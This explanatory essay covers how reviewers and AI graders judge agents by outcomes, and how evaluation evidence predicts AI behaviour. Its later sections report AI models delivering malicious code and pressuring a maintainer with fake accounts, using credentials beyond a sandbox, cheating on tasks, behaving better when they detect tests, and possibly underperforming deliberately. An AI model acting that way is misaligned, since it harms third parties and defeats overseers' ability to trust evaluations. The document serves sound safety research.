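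Knowing the outcome may distort the review partly by changing what reviewers pay attention to. After a patient dies on the operating table, the risk of death seems a stronger argument against operating, even though the risk was 8 percent all along. Baron and Hershey found signs of this in some of their cases but not others. Some students also treated luck as a personal quality, and one wrote that a good outcome showed the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

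### Hindsight bias

Outcome bias can affect even a reviewer who has the odds right, whereas hindsight bias makes people who know what happened think it was more predictable than it was. Suppose the invoicing patch had a 90 percent chance of working, and it fails. An owner who says anyone could have seen the failure coming shows hindsight bias. If the owner accepts the 90 percent figure but still calls the approval a bad decision because the patch failed, that is outcome bias.

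*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the classic 1975 demonstration that people judge an outcome more likely when they are told it happened. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then estimated the probability of four possible endings. Some were also told how the war had ended, often falsely. On average, students who were not told the ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8 percent, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. Across several stories, being told an ending raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

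Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after severe setbacks. Students told that the British won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 out of 7, while those told that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.11. Someone reading an agent's log after a failure may similarly pick out a line that would have seemed routine before the failure.

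Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. This barely helped, since knowing the ending still raised its estimated probability by 9.2 points. The difference from 10.8 was small enough to be chance.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the experiment and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, involved 890 people and found an effect of *d* = 0.60. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. The evidence from this design is therefore less secure than the evidence for outcome bias.

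The two errors need different safeguards. If the owner writes down the chance of failure before approving a patch, nobody can later claim that the failure was obvious. But the written estimate won't stop the owner from judging the approval by its result. Baron and Hershey's students were given the odds and still judged decisions by their results.

### Near misses and narrow wins

Outcome bias also makes bad processes look better when they happen to succeed. A near miss is a kind of lucky success, because only chance prevented a disaster. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and both ratings differed significantly from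 the rating after the failure.

In further studies, people who knew about a near miss made riskier choices than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the near miss made people feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. A lower estimate could have made the riskier choices sensible, because surviving a danger is some evidence that it is smaller than it seemed.

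Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied why some near misses lead to complacency and others to action. According to their abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people underestimate later dangers when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. If the owner records only that the invoicing patch passed, the next reviewer will probably see a success. A note that it passed because the tests used only one invoice would make the danger much clearer.

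Professional coaches, who are experts with a lot at stake, show the same bias. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, found that professional football coaches were more likely to revise their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the margin was too narrow to reveal much about the team. The version published in 2015 under the same title found the same pattern in basketball. According to *The Blame Game*, an article in Behavioral Scientist by one of the economists, coaches in more than 20,000 NBA games were 17 percent more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Meier, Flepp and Franck later confirmed the basketball result in *Replication*.

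Opponents' free throws provide a cleaner test because a coach has no control over how well the other team shoots them. According to Dawn's *Sometimes you win, sometimes you lose* (2014), when opponents made 80 percent of their free throws instead of an expected 70, the coach was half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. The effect is small, but the coach had no reason to react at all. The economists estimated that hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team per season, according to BYU's *moral victories might spare you losing again*.

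A coach who has just lost may also change the line-up to be seen doing something, because club owners judge by results too. An engineer who rewrites an agent's prompt after every failure but leaves it alone after every narrow success may be under similar pressure from managers.

### Right answers mislead AI graders

Developers often use one model to grade another's work, and these graders can also be too generous when the answer is right. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built a set of maths solutions called VAIR ("valid answer, invalid reasoning"). They altered correct solutions by shuffling the steps, removing an essential step, or editing the problem to remove a fact the solution used. They also had a model write circular arguments for the right answer. Graders marked each solution from 0 to 3, and any mark below 3 for a flawed solution counted as correct.

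Each of the nine models solved at least 94.7 percent of the original problems. When both the reasoning and the answer were wrong, each caught at least 97.4 percent of the flawed solutions. When the reasoning was wrong but the answer was right, GPT-5 caught 51.6 percent and gave the rest full marks. The older o1 caught 25.2 percent, and Claude Fable 5 did best, at 83.4 percent.

In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks, and the student has to find the number of trucks. The circular solution consisted of a lot of invented jargon and the claim that the answer must be 20 because 20 is the number that works. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation the student never wrote.

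Sun and colleagues also tested 195 people, using only the easier, school-level problems. These people solved 80.8 percent of the problems and caught 74.5 percent of the flawed solutions with right answers. This gap of about six points is far smaller than most of the models' gaps, partly because the people were worse at solving the problems. They also marked down about 17 percent of flawless solutions, while no model marked down more than 9.5 percent. Fable 5 was better than people at both catching flaws and accepting flawless solutions, but most of the other models caught fewer flaws than people did.

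Some of the models' errors may reflect leniency about presentation. A grader who can easily supply a missing step may not deduct a mark for its absence, and people did little better than chance on those solutions. To test whether the right answer helped cause the errors, Sun and colleagues took solutions that four smaller models had wrongly accepted and increased the final answer by one. Between 50 and 87 percent of the verdicts then changed. Some of these changes were correct, because a solution with a wrong answer is wrong. A related test gives stronger evidence. The researchers left the text alone but replaced the model's internal activity for the right answer with its activity for a wrong one. In their explanations, the graders then excused or overlooked the flawed steps much less often.

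Tutoring software has a similar problem. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) studied it in 20,964 answers from real pupils. One question asked for (−8) − (−5). A pupil might reason that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the numbers are negative, so the answer is −3. That is correct, but the same reasoning gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3. Only 1.6 percent of the responses combined a right answer with a misconception, and 71 percent of those came from two questions.

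A small model trained for the task caught 57 percent of these cases, although it caught 98 percent of the misconceptions behind wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash caught 84 percent but raised about four false alarms for every real case, so a teacher could not rely on its flags alone. Imran and Bulathwela suggest choosing numbers so that common mistakes give wrong answers, which makes the outcome more informative, as a second December order would in the shop's tests.

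### The effect of a trusted answer

A grader that has the correct answer should be better at finding mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 237 solutions that three leading models wrote to hard physics questions. Physicists and AI models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. Eight models, including one that had written some of the solutions, then graded the solutions with and without the correct answer.

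When the graders had the correct answer, their average balanced accuracy rose from 63.7 to 79.6 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions that a grader flags and the share of sound ones that the grader passes. A program that only compared final answers would have scored higher, at 88.8 percent. In a second experiment with seven of the graders, the researchers replaced the true answer with a false one and still described it as known to be correct.

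| What changed | Solutions graded | Change in the share flagged, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Graders received the true answer | Wrong answer | +29.9 |
| Graders received the true answer | Right answer, but a false step | −8.3 |
| The solution's own wrong answer replaced the true one | Wrong answer | −65.9 |
| Another model's wrong answer replaced the true one | No errors | +58.0 |

The fall of 8.3 points does not show that a true answer hides flaws. It comes from only 24 solutions, and its 95 percent interval runs from −19.6 to +3.0. Most of those solutions also weren't lucky. In 22 of them, the mistake was on a side issue, the model corrected it, or the conclusion held up anyway. In one of the other two, the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency moves up or down when a mute is fitted. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude falls,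 which is a different quantity.

The swaps are much better evidence, because each solution stayed the same and only the supplied answer changed. In 177 cases, a grader without the answer had identified the exact step that was wrong. Graders passed 55 percent of these solutions when given a false answer that matched the solution's, compared with 1 percent when given the true answer. False answers also led graders to find faults in sound solutions. In 83 percent of the sound solutions newly flagged for this reason, graders objected to a particular step of the reasoning rather than to the conclusion.

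A reviewer can reasonably suspect a solution that contradicts an answer known to be correct, but that suspicion doesn't justify blaming a sound step. Reference answers are also sometimes wrong. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 of the benchmark's questions closely and judged 16 of the official answers to be wrong or physically unsound.

### Judging before the outcome is known

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome does not seem to be enough. It barely helped Fischhoff's students, and Yeadon and colleagues warned their graders that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning. Asking reviewers to think about the decision maker's aims first is more promising. Aiyer and colleagues cite 2016 experiments by Sezer and colleagues in which drawing attention to people's intentions before asking for a rating reduced outcome bias.

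Blinded review goes further by hiding the outcome until the reviewer has judged the process. This removes the distortion, but the reviewer still needs the skill to judge the process. Among physics solutions with right answers, graders were poor at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning whether or not they had the answer, with a balanced accuracy of 58.6 percent without it and 59.7 percent with it. Blinding also withholds useful evidence from a reviewer who knows little about the process.

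A compromise is for reviewers to record a blind verdict, then see the outcome and have a chance to revise. Yeadon and colleagues tested this too. With this method, graders named the exact false step in 41.8 percent of flawed solutions, compared with 37.9 percent when they had the answer from the start and 26.1 percent when they never had it. But seeing the answer also led them to withdraw some correct objections to solutions with right answers. The blind verdict should therefore stay on file beside the revised one, so that someone can ask why the reviewer changed it.

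Hiding the outcome is not always possible. Sun and colleagues found that model graders often solve the problem and then check whether the answer matches, so withholding the answer key won't keep a capable grader blind to the outcome. Reviewers of an incident know that something went wrong because the incident prompted the review.

### Separate marks for process and outcome

Process scoring grades the reasoning separately from the answer. *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) adapts the idea to tutoring, with one mark for the answer and another for the method. If the answer is right but the explanation is too short to judge, the grader can choose "needs clarification". With only two options, the grader would have to either fail pupils who understood the method but explained it briefly or pass pupils who were confused.

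According to Imran and Bulathwela, preliminary experiments suggest that graded marks of this kind help. The marks record when a success was lucky, which a single score would hide. However, a second mark is not independent if the same grader gives it after seeing the answer. The right answer still influenced the VAIR graders, even though they had instructions and examples telling them to mark down flawed reasoning. It is probably safest for one grader to mark the method blind while another grader, or a program, marks the answer.

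### Reviewing successes

Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. A company that reviews only failures will miss every lucky success. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 patches and 900 pass. Yu and colleagues' stricter tests rejected roughly one in five passing patches. If one in five of the agent's passes is lucky, there are 180 lucky successes and 100 failures. A random sample of 20 passes would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one lucky success. If only 2 percent of passes were lucky, the company would need to review about 150 passes to have a 95 percent chance of finding one.

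Reviewers also need to compare failures with successes. Suppose a review finds that the agent had not read the surrounding code before 12 of 20 failed patches. If the agent also hadn't read it before 12 of 20 successful patches, the omission doesn't explain the failures, though it would look like a cause to someone who reviewed only the failures.

Outcome bias could distort these reviews too, because a reviewer who knows that all the cases succeeded may be inclined to approve them. The company could mix successes with failures and cut each record off just before the result. Mixing cases this way would also make blinding possible after an incident, if the reviewers had not already heard about it.

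None of the experiments on people or AI graders described here tested whether reviewing successes makes a system more reliable. They also did not establish when the useful information in an outcome outweighs the distortion it causes. That question is easier to study with AI agents, because researchers can run an agent many times on similar tasks and measure how good its process is. They could then randomly assign reviewers to see one run without its outcome, with its outcome from the start, or with its outcome revealed after a first review, and ask each reviewer to predict the agent's success rate on new tasks. If the reviewers who saw the outcome from the start made the worst predictions, that would be a strong argument for blinding. About 64 reviewers per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

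Testing whether reviewing successes helps would take longer. A company could randomly assign some teams to review 20 failures a month and others to review 10 failures and 10 randomly chosen successes, then compare how often their agents fail on new tasks over the following year. Because every team would review the same number of cases, the comparison would show whether reviewing successes helps enough to justify reviewing fewer failures.

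## Do the reasons predict what a record cannot?

Reviewers study past runs mainly to learn what a system will do next. Hardly anyone disputes that a long record is a good guide when the next cases resemble the old ones, but people disagree about what to do when conditions change. Those who judge by the record would wait for results under the new conditions, because they trust counted outcomes more than theories about causes. Others think that someone who knows why a system succeeded can often predict which changes will make it fail.

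How much this matters depends on how much harm waiting could do. The shop's owner can learn from one wrong invoice that the agent's patch doesn't work, but a hospital might discover a similar failure from deaths.

### When the treatment changes

The pneumonia network is the standard example. It relied on a shortcut when it rated patients with asthma as low risk, because asthma was correlated with survival only as long as hospitals gave those patients intensive care.

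Some invented figures show why more data would not have helped. Suppose 5 percent of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they get intensive care, and 20 percent die if they don't. A network trained on the hospital's records predicts 5 percent, and it is right about next year's patients too. The hospital then starts sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 6 percent. Patients with asthma no longer get intensive care, and 20 percent of them die. Another ten years of records from before the change would only have made the 5 percent estimate more precise.

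A doctor who knew that intensive care was keeping these patients' risk low could have predicted this. Someone who instead believed that people with asthma notice breathing trouble sooner and reach hospital earlier would have expected their risk to stay low after the change. Both explanations fit the record equally well, but they lead to opposite decisions.

### Equal scores, different rules

Language researchers ran into the same problem in 2019. In a task called natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen suspected that models were mostly checking whether the sentences used the same words, which usually gave the right answer on the standard test. They wrote sentence pairs where this shortcut failed, and leading models of the time got most of them wrong.

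In a follow-up, McCoy, Junghyun Min and Linzen trained the same model 100 times on the same data, changing only the random choices in training. All 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the standard test. But on sentence pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second, their scores ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google found similar differences among equally accurate models in several fields, including medical imaging. They called the problem underspecification, because the training data and the test do not determine which of many possible rules a model learns.

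Current models handle such sentences easily, but models with equal scores can still follow different rules. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model did not go through with an attack, they looked for the main reason in its stated reasoning.

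| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
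| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same record here, but GPT-5.5 would be more worrying if attacks became easier, because it mostly cited obstacles as its reason for not attacking. Järviniemi and colleagues make the same point about all three models that did so. The forecast relies on stated reasoning, which may not be faithful, and the researchers describe these results as indicative. A direct test would remove the obstacles and count the attacks again.

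### Repairs that hide a fault

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave more widely, and developers have proposed several repairs. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied three that appear to work on existing tests. After each of the three, models still misbehaved under particular triggers.

One fix is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Of these, 20 percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. They asked the model eight general questions 100 times each, along with a version of each question that mentioned fish or the sea. The model gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3 percent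 were when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry.

The rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.4 percent after 800 faultless answers, but only for questions like the ones asked. A standard test of truthfulness would not have revealed the problem either, because the model scored as well on it as it had before the training.

The researchers also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. This time the trigger was a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as Python code.

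| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers without the trigger | Misaligned answers with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who discovers a fault after training is more likely to try to repair it by training the model further on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models then did well on ordinary questions but could still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code.

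The remaining repair, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour acceptable. It is meant to teach the model to follow the instruction rather than acquire a general habit. In these experiments, the instruction became a trigger for the bad behaviour, as did harmless prompts of a similar form and even prompts with the opposite meaning. The problem was generally smaller, but remained, when the model had written its own training examples or when the examples included reasoning.

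The experiments were small and artificial, and Dubiński and colleagues think the repairs may still be worth using, since they also reduced misbehaviour when a trigger was present. The ordinary test results alone would have given no reason to hold these models back, but someone who knew about the fish recipes could have guessed which questions to ask. Knowing the cause showed the researchers where to look, but it would not have let them predict the rates of misaligned answers without running the tests. On one question, misaligned answers became less common as the share of insecure code rose past a certain point.

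### Good behaviour in tests

A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The resemblance to a test is then like asthma in the pneumonia data, because it accompanies good behaviour in every case the developer has measured but may be missing when the model is in use.

This makes the improvement in AISI's exercises hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, judging by its reasoning. Later Claude models raised it much more often and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the change.

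The same question applies to Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Anthropic tested it on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to restrict what a model can reach. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of them, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, the more restricted version of the same model, also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected a test. In an AISI test of a pre-release version, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

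A test could be nearly useless if the model usually recognises it as a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2 percent of tests, 100 test runs are almost certain to expose it. If it recognises 96 percent, it will misbehave in only 0.4 percent of runs, and 100 runs will have a 67 percent chance of showing nothing wrong.

This is a worst case, because the 96 percent figure counts runs in which the model considered the possibility, and a model can do that without changing its behaviour. Some models also suspect a simulation during real use, so some of the caution caused by suspicion might carry over. Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack them more freely. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of AISI's runs that its tool results were fabricated,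 so its 32 percent attack rate may not apply to real systems.

Developers therefore need to know how much awareness changes behaviour, as well as how common it is. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with access to the model's internals connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

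A counterfactual test can provide such an estimate. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment. The added line may also have acted like a clearer instruction, reminding the model that someone cared how it behaved. Still, a developer who saw only the 7 percent would have badly underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheats when the prompt doesn't mention a test.

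More realistic tests help only partly. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a tool the institute built to imitate the setting in which a coding agent works inside an AI company. When the institute ran real tasks through the tool, three Claude models could not reliably tell the results from genuine use. When asked, they could still tell alignment tests from genuine use, so the models must have recognized the tests from the tasks themselves. None of the three sabotaged the safety research they were supposed to help with, but this would be stronger evidence if they had been unable to spot the tests.

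Anthropic accepts that the problem may be larger than its measurements suggest. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Models could also deliberately do badly in tests of dangerous abilities, which would make them seem less capable than they are.

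### Karnofsky's four problems

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made a broader version of this argument in 2022. Engineers can learn a lot about real car crashes by crashing test cars, but Karnofsky thinks a reassuring safety test of an AI system may be much less informative, for four reasons.

The Lance Armstrong problem is that a system may only look well behaved. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed clean while many of his rivals were caught doping, but investigators later concluded that he had used drugs throughout his career. If tests detect less deception from an AI system after retraining, the system may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving people or at judging when it would be caught.

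The King Lear problem is named after the king whose daughters flattered him until he gave up his kingdom, then turned on him. An AI system might likewise behave well only while people can retrain it or switch it off, and nobody can safely test how it behaves once they have really lost that ability.

Karnofsky's other two problems are about systems that do not exist yet. The first is that drawing conclusions about them from today's weaker systems is like testing a drug only on mice. The second is that systems far beyond human abilities would be even stranger, and he compares preparing for them to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials.

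The lab mice problem has eased since 2022, because researchers now have examples of deception. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to approve the change. Peralice's experiment suggests that researchers can sometimes measure the Armstrong problem too. The King Lear problem is harder, since a record made before a loss of control can't include what happens afterward. Karnofsky hopes that research on models' internal workings might help. But an explanation based on today's models may not fit later ones, so his last two problems apply to explanations as well as records.

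### Predicting new tasks from a record

People who favour records can point out that a record sometimes predicts behaviour on new tasks, if researchers summarise it well. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) measured propensities, which are steady tendencies such as caution or answering questions beyond one's knowledge. More of an ability is always better, but a model can have too much or too little of a tendency, so they gave each task a range of the tendency within which a model is likely to succeed.

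One of their questions offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The $30 option is worth most on average, at $15. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500. On a scale where higher numbers mean more caution, the band for this question runs from −3 to 1. The chance of success is

P(success) = *A* × σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − θ)), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*)

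Here θ is the model's tendency, *l* and *u* are the lower and upper ends of the band, *a* sets how sharply success falls off at the ends, and *A* scales the highest value to 1. If *a* is 1.65, a model in the middle of the band, at −1, always succeeds. A model at 1 succeeds about 54 percent of the time, and a model at 3 succeeds about 4 percent of the time.

The researchers used a language model to assign the bands, then estimated each tested model's θ from its right and wrong answers. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Combining tendencies with abilities gave better predictions than using either alone.

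These predictions could be made without knowing why a model was cautious, but they required a good description of what each new task demands, which a success rate alone does not provide. The method has limits. The researchers deliberately pushed the models towards one extreme or the other and used easy multiple-choice questions so that the tendencies would stand out. A single number for each tendency also would not have revealed the fault in the model trained on fish recipes, which behaved well until someone mentioned the sea.

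### An explanation that predicted badly

A plausible explanation can be worse than none. While attacking people in July, Mythos 5 called them "personas", so the obvious explanation for the attacks was that it thought they were simulated. If that belief was the cause, evidence that the people were real should have stopped it.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by restarting the model just before it submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to add signs that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and simulated everything the model did next. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it kept attacking in every run they observed, even after 16 edits. When they also added a section telling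 it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Someone who accepted the obvious explanation would have expected the attacks to stop after a few edits. Asking the model would not have given a better prediction, because its answers changed long before its behaviour did. Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues now think Mythos 5 uses a kind of motivated reasoning, looking for grounds to believe that its current plan is acceptable. They suspect this comes from training that favours finishing tasks, but describe their evidence for that as fairly indirect. Their explanation should be tested in the same way as the one it replaced.

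### A contest between forecasters

A forecasting contest could settle much of the disagreement. One group of forecasters would get a system's record, and another would get the same record plus an explanation of the results. Both groups would predict how often the system would fail under new conditions, and the organisers would then run the system under those conditions and score the predictions.

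The scoring could work as follows for the model trained on fish recipes. A forecaster who had seen only its ordinary results would probably predict no misaligned answers to the question about a fishing trip, while one who had read about the recipes might predict 10 percent. The measured rate was 8.7 percent, so their squared errors would be about 76 and 2, respectively. A third forecaster who wrongly blamed, for example, training on insecure code might predict 20 percent for coding questions and do worse than both if the real rate were zero.

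The people who write the explanations should not choose the conditions, because they could pick ones that their explanations fit. Some conditions should stay the same as before, because the record ought to be enough there and an explanation might lead forecasters to change a good estimate. Another group of forecasters should receive a plausible but false explanation, to show how much a wrong one harms their forecasts.

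Finding an explanation also takes time and computing power that a developer could use for more testing. For a fair comparison, the forecasters without an explanation should get the same amount of both for extra test runs. They might choose a wider range of prompts and come across the fishing question by luck.

The contest would also need many systems, because even a thousand forecasts about one model show only whether the explanation of that model was useful. If both groups forecast every system and their errors typically differ by half a standard deviation, about 34 systems would give an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

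Romero-Alvarado and colleagues compared formulas in a similar way and found that adding tendencies to abilities improved the predictions. However, they estimated the tendencies from outcomes, so the result supports a richer record as much as explanations. Karvonen and colleagues' experiments on odd behaviour could supply questions for human forecasters.

Where the explanations come from might matter most. If researchers plant a behaviour and tell the forecasters about it, the contest measures how much a correct explanation helps. Developers usually have to rely on what an investigator can find, and on AuditBench an investigator using ordinary chat identified the hidden behaviour only about a third of the time. A contest that used investigators' conclusions, including the wrong ones, would show whether looking for reasons improves predictions in practice.

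## How sure can one be of a causal explanation?

An explanation that sounds right can predict badly, so anyone who relies on one needs to know how far to trust it. Suppose the shop's agent sometimes sends an invoice before the owner has approved it. The owner suspects the cause is a line in the system prompt that tells the agent to finish each task without asking questions. In tests, the agent sends an unapproved invoice in 6 percent of runs with the line and 2 percent of runs without it.

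The owner may be unsure how much the line raises the rate, since the tests included a limited number of runs, and whether it caused last Tuesday's incident, since some incidents happen without it. The owner may also have missed the real cause.

An interval can express uncertainty about the size of the effect, and a probability can express uncertainty about Tuesday. To allow for a missed cause, one must reserve some probability for explanations nobody has thought of. More runs will narrow the interval but may do little to reduce the other two uncertainties.

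### How large is the effect?

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, distinguish confidence intervals from credible intervals. A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals would contain the true value in 95 percent of repeated studies. A 95 percent credible interval has a 95 percent chance of containing the true value, which is how people often misread confidence intervals. To calculate a credible interval, the tester must state how likely each possible value seemed before the test. Järviniemi and colleagues' intervals for the effects of goals and threats are credible intervals.

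With thousands of runs, the two kinds of interval are usually almost the same. But the usual formula works badly when incidents are rare, as they often are. If the agent sends an unapproved invoice in two of 100 runs, the formula gives a range of −0.7 to 4.7 percent, although a rate cannot be negative. With no incidents, it gives a range of zero width, a mistake that the rule of three avoids. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval, a confidence interval designed for proportions, or a credible interval that treats all rates as equally likely before seeing the data. For two incidents in 100 runs, both give about 0.6 to 7.0 percent.

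To compare the runs with and without the line, the owner can divide one rate by the other. The result is the risk ratio (RR), here 6 ÷ 2 = 3. If *a* of *n* runs with the line and *b* of *n* runs without it lead to incidents, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from RR ÷ *k* to RR × *k*, where

*k* = e^(1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* − 2/*n*))

With 100 runs of each kind, the interval is about 0.6 to 14.5, so the line might make incidents 14 times as common or cut their rate by more than a third. With 2,000 runs of each kind and the same rates, the interval is about 2.1 to 4.3, and the owner can be fairly sure that the line makes incidents more common.

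This calculation treats every run as a separate task. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, warns that when testers sample the same item repeatedly, the true standard error can be more than three times the usual estimate. If it were three times as large here, the interval from 2,000 runs would widen to between 1.04 and 8.6.

Testing many suspected causes also produces false discoveries, because the largest of 20 measured effects is probably an overestimate. When a reanalysis in *evalci* corrected a public ranking of models for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

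These intervals do not account for flaws in an experiment's design. Aditya and Gerson gave Kimi K2 Thinking a number-guessing task in which it could cheat by opening the file that held the answer. It cheated in 76.8 percent of runs when the prompt presented the task as a serious assessment, and in 56.5 percent when the prompt presented it as a casual game. This 20-point drop may understate the effect of being assessed, because the casual version also led the model to treat the task more often as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. More runs would have narrowed the interval without correcting this error.

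### Did it cause this incident?

Even if the line triples the rate, it may not have caused Tuesday's incident. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) illustrates the difference with the example of Ann, who has a headache. In a large trial, 30 percent of people who took aspirin recovered, compared with 12 percent of those who did not. These figures are what Ann needs to decide whether to take aspirin. But if she has already taken it and recovered, she can't tell from them whether the aspirin was responsible, because she might have recovered without it, and nobody can observe whether she would have.

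The probability of causation is the chance that an outcome that followed a factor would not have occurred without it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that the outcome's rates with and without the factor usually determine only a range for this probability. Suppose that out of 100 of the shop's tasks, six lead to an incident with the line and two do without it. At most two of the six incidents would have happened anyway, so the line caused at least four, and the probability of causation is at least 4/6, or about 0.67.

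The true figure could be higher, because the line may also prevent some incidents. Without the line, the agent might ask the owner a question and mistake a vague reply for approval. If both of the incidents that happen without the line are of this kind, none of the six would have happened anyway, and the probability is 1. In general, if *p*₁ is the rate with the factor and *p*₀ the rate without it, the probability of causation (PC) satisfies

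1 − 1/RR ≤ PC ≤ (1 − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₁

A lower bound below 0 counts as 0, and an upper bound above 1 counts as 1. For Ann, the range is 0.6 to 1.

| Runs with the line and without it | Risk ratio | Lower bound on the probability of causation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rates known | 3 | 0.67 |
| 2,000 of each | 2.1 to 4.3 | 0.53 to 0.77 |
| 100 of each | 0.6 to 14.5 | 0 to 0.93 |

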